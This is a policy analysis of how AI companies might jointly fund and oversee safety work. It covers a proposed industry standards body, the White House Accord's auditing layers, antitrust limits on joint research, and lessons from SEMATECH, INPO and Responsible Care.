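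### A planned standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that he expected the industry to provide most of the money. On September 15 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

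The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the three companies hoped to launch their own body, free of government oversight and provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stocktwits' *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* adds that the body would set qualifications for auditors, write guidelines for reporting incidents and define how companies should carry out voluntary safety commitments. The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but the White House told them to reach a consensus within the industry first.

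Most of these tasks concern safety effort. Incident reports would add to shared knowledge, and tests that the body ran itself might too. Its planners disagreed about whether it should run any, and some thought the government's own testing centre lacked the resources to examine frontier models thoroughly.

The comparison with FINRA also leaves out the main reason brokers obey it. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong, so FINRA can put a firm out of business by expelling it, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. An AI company that left the new authority could keep selling its products. The authority would have little power over its members unless customers, insurers or governments refused to deal with non-members.

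### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor should then assess both, and an independent committee of the board should make sure the company fixes any problems.

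CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies accepted dates for these steps at a meeting with officials on December 3. They are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date.

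The audits should reveal something about each company's safety effort, but the results may be hard to compare. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories have no common auditor and no single method of testing. Two companies could pass after very different examinations, and an auditor that depends on a company for its fees has a reason to be lenient. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might eventually make the audits more alike.

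A company that breaks the accord faces no direct penalty. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. It may still acquire some legal weight, because the Justice Department cited it in a December memo on the internal controls it expects of companies, as Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*. A signatory under criminal investigation might therefore have to explain why its controls fell short.

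The accord does not commit anyone to fund research or publish findings, and it does not limit speed. In Gan's model, extra safety work without a speed limit leads labs to race faster. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI take part in both the accord and the Forum. Microsoft belongs to the Forum but did not sign the accord, although its chief executive attended the White House meeting. xAI and Nvidia signed but do not belong to the Forum. A firm's conduct in one body may therefore have little effect on its standing in the other.

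Companies also continue to endorse general principles, which requires little of them. The Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026) reported that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published guidelines for responsible AI on December 4, as the major companies gathered in London for an event with King Charles III.

### When competition law permits joint research

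A company can publish its own findings without making any agreement with its competitors. Competition law becomes relevant when companies plan research together, exchange unpublished results or make their contributions depend on one another's.

In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, courts treat some agreements, such as those whose only purpose is to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their justification. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm considers an agreement to fund safety research jointly, while each company sets its own timetable, much easier to defend than an agreement to slow development together.

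| Activity | Likely treatment under US law |
|---|---|
| Warning competitors about a jailbreak | Low risk if the exchange is narrow and technical |
| Developing a safety test together | Rule of reason |
| Exchanging release dates or plans for training | Higher risk, because competitors could use them to coordinate |
| Agreeing to slow development | Highest risk, because a court may treat it as a restriction of output |

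The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some additional protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to genuine joint research. If the partners notify the authorities, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses, not triple that amount as in other antitrust cases. According to the legal journal Just Security, however, notification seldom suits AI safety work, which moves too fast for formal contracts. Companies can also ask the authorities for an opinion in advance, but the answer often takes months.

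The FTC (the Federal Trade Commission) and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. A narrower statement from 2014 still covers cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement assures companies that properly designed exchanges of technical information about threats are unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That description would fit much of what the Forum's members share, but the statement doesn't settle whether competitors may discuss release dates or the speed of development.

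AI companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to discuss safety with each other. Lehane thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could do so without one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. They may have had different conversations in mind, since Amodei was also proposing that companies coordinate a slowdown. Several current and former officials agree with Lehane about ordinary safety work. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

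FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suspects that companies could use safety as a pretext for keeping out new competitors. Giving his personal opinion, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because he thinks they want barriers to entry (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind such a waiver.

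Their concern is plausible even if the large companies sincerely care about safety. Suppose a new standard requires a $5 million audit. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion a year, but 25 percent for a start-up with $20 million. Private sharing can have a similar effect if only established companies qualify. A start-up can't meet the Forum's requirement for a record of safety work until it has had time to build one.

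Measures against free-riding can also exclude new companies. If the dominant companies jointly refuse to share findings with a competitor, a court might treat the refusal as an illegal boycott. Mondaq advises collaborating companies to adopt safeguards on participation and to assess whether the arrangement could exclude others. A club that admitted any developer willing to contribute on published terms would be easier to defend than one that chose its members case by case.

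Private lawsuits are a further risk. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a case filed in September 2026 by subscribers to the companies' chatbots. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They object to the agreement, not to each company slowing down by itself, so a victory for them wouldn't make joint research illegal. It might still lead cautious lawyers to advise against any meeting where competitors could discuss both research and slowing development.

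Competition law seems to be less of an obstacle to safety research than the debate suggests. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that in mid-September the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he would meet any AI company with a concern, and that none had asked. By early October companies had approached regulators and Congress, but according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* they wanted a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

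### SEMATECH and research spending

Fourteen American chipmakers founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve their manufacturing methods, because Japanese companies were overtaking them. Each member paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year, and many sent engineers to a shared site in Austin, Texas. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget. Only paying members got early access to the results.

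Members were still reluctant to share their best production methods. SEMATECH therefore shifted towards helping the suppliers of chipmaking equipment, so that all the members could buy better machines. This made cooperation easier, but it also benefited non-members that bought the same machines. Three of the fourteen members left in the early 1990s.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two explanations of what companies gained by joining SEMATECH. Members' total research spending should have risen if companies joined to commit themselves and their competitors to more of the research that benefits everyone, and fallen if they joined to avoid duplicating one another's work. Comparing members with other chipmakers before and after 1987, they estimated that SEMATECH reduced its members' research spending by about $300 million a year.

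Lower spending doesn't necessarily mean less research. Suppose three companies would each spend 10 to develop the same test. If they develop it together, they might spend 12 in total instead of a combined 30, and each still gets the test. Irwin and Klenow could measure what chipmakers spent but not how much they learned, so they could not show directly that members had eliminated duplication. Members also chose to join, and they may have differed from other chipmakers in ways that affected their later spending.

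The result also raises doubts about whether the subsidy was needed. If SEMATECH saved its members money, they had a reason to pay for it themselves, as they did after federal funding ended in 1996. In the two-stage model, joint planning raises research only when spillovers are large enough, but much knowledge of chip production stayed inside each company. Joint safety research could likewise reduce AI companies' safety budgets without reducing what they learn, so a smaller budget would not by itself be a sign of free-riding.

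### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island made them aware of the hazard they shared. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs. Members pay fees, lend experienced staff, and report equipment failures and other incidents. INPO analyses the reports and sends the lessons to every plant.

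Teams of staff from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and engineers from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and rate it. The public doesn't see the ratings, which makes it easier for operators to be candid. But at an annual meeting, the chief executives learn how their plants compare, and those with weak ratings have to face competitors and partners whose business an accident at their plants could ruin. The industry's mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

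Pressure from other companies was not always enough to change how a plant was run. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe criticism of the company's management, and the top executives soon left. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the sociologist Joseph Rees concluded that INPO depended on having the regulator's power behind it.

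Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the end of the 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but regulation also became stricter and operators gained experience, so the decline doesn't show how much INPO would have achieved alone. The decline also reflects better practice at each plant more than new research, which makes INPO a better precedent for sharing incident reports and checking safety effort than for funding new research.

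### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry adopted the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members to follow codes on areas such as pollution, workers' safety and emergency planning. All members stood to gain from a better public image for the industry. But they assessed their own progress, and the programme had no explicit penalties for those that did little.

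King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies. They found no evidence that joining led companies to improve faster. Relative to what their size and line of business would predict, members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies with poor environmental records may have joined for the reputation and left the expensive changes to others.

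King and Lenox measured emissions, so their results don't show whether members learned more from one another about preventing accidents. The comparison also can't account for every other difference between members and non-members. Even so, the results are evidence against relying on a shared hazard and a public promise alone. In the 2000s the association began to require certification by outside auditors, an admission that self-assessment had not been enough.

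### Features present and missing in AI

| Feature | Older example | Situation in AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee that depends on sales | SEMATECH | Absent from the funds described here |
| Shared research site with members' staff | SEMATECH | Missing |
| Public and private money in one fund | SEMATECH | Present in the Alignment Project, on a small scale |
| Exchange of incident reports and warnings | INPO | Present among the Forum's six members |
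| Regular inspection | INPO | Beginning, with auditors and outside assessors |
| Insurer that rewards safer members | INPO | Missing |
| US regulator that can shut down an unsafe operator | INPO | Missing |
| Promises without penalties | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Present in the White House Accord |

AI companies also lack the separate markets that most nuclear operators had when they founded INPO. Most operators had a monopoly on selling electricity in their own territory, so they lost no customers by helping another operator run its reactor safely. AI companies compete for the same customers, which gives them more reason to withhold findings even if they share the same fear of an accident. They would therefore probably tell one another less than INPO's record suggests, except about threats such as jailbreaks, where they would lose little business by sharing.

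The White House Accord resembles Responsible Care in its early years, but it will have outside auditors from the start and has only six signatories, so each company's failures should be easier to notice. However, the audits can't reveal free-riding on research, because a company could pass every one by applying findings that others paid for.

A membership fee like SEMATECH's would be easier to introduce. If each of the Forum's six members paid SEMATECH's maximum of $15 million a year, they would raise $90 million, or 30 times the Forum's revenue in its 2025 financial year. An auditor could quickly check the payments, and a member that didn't pay would lose access to unpublished results. But a fee secures only money, and SEMATECH's members still kept their best methods to themselves after paying theirs.
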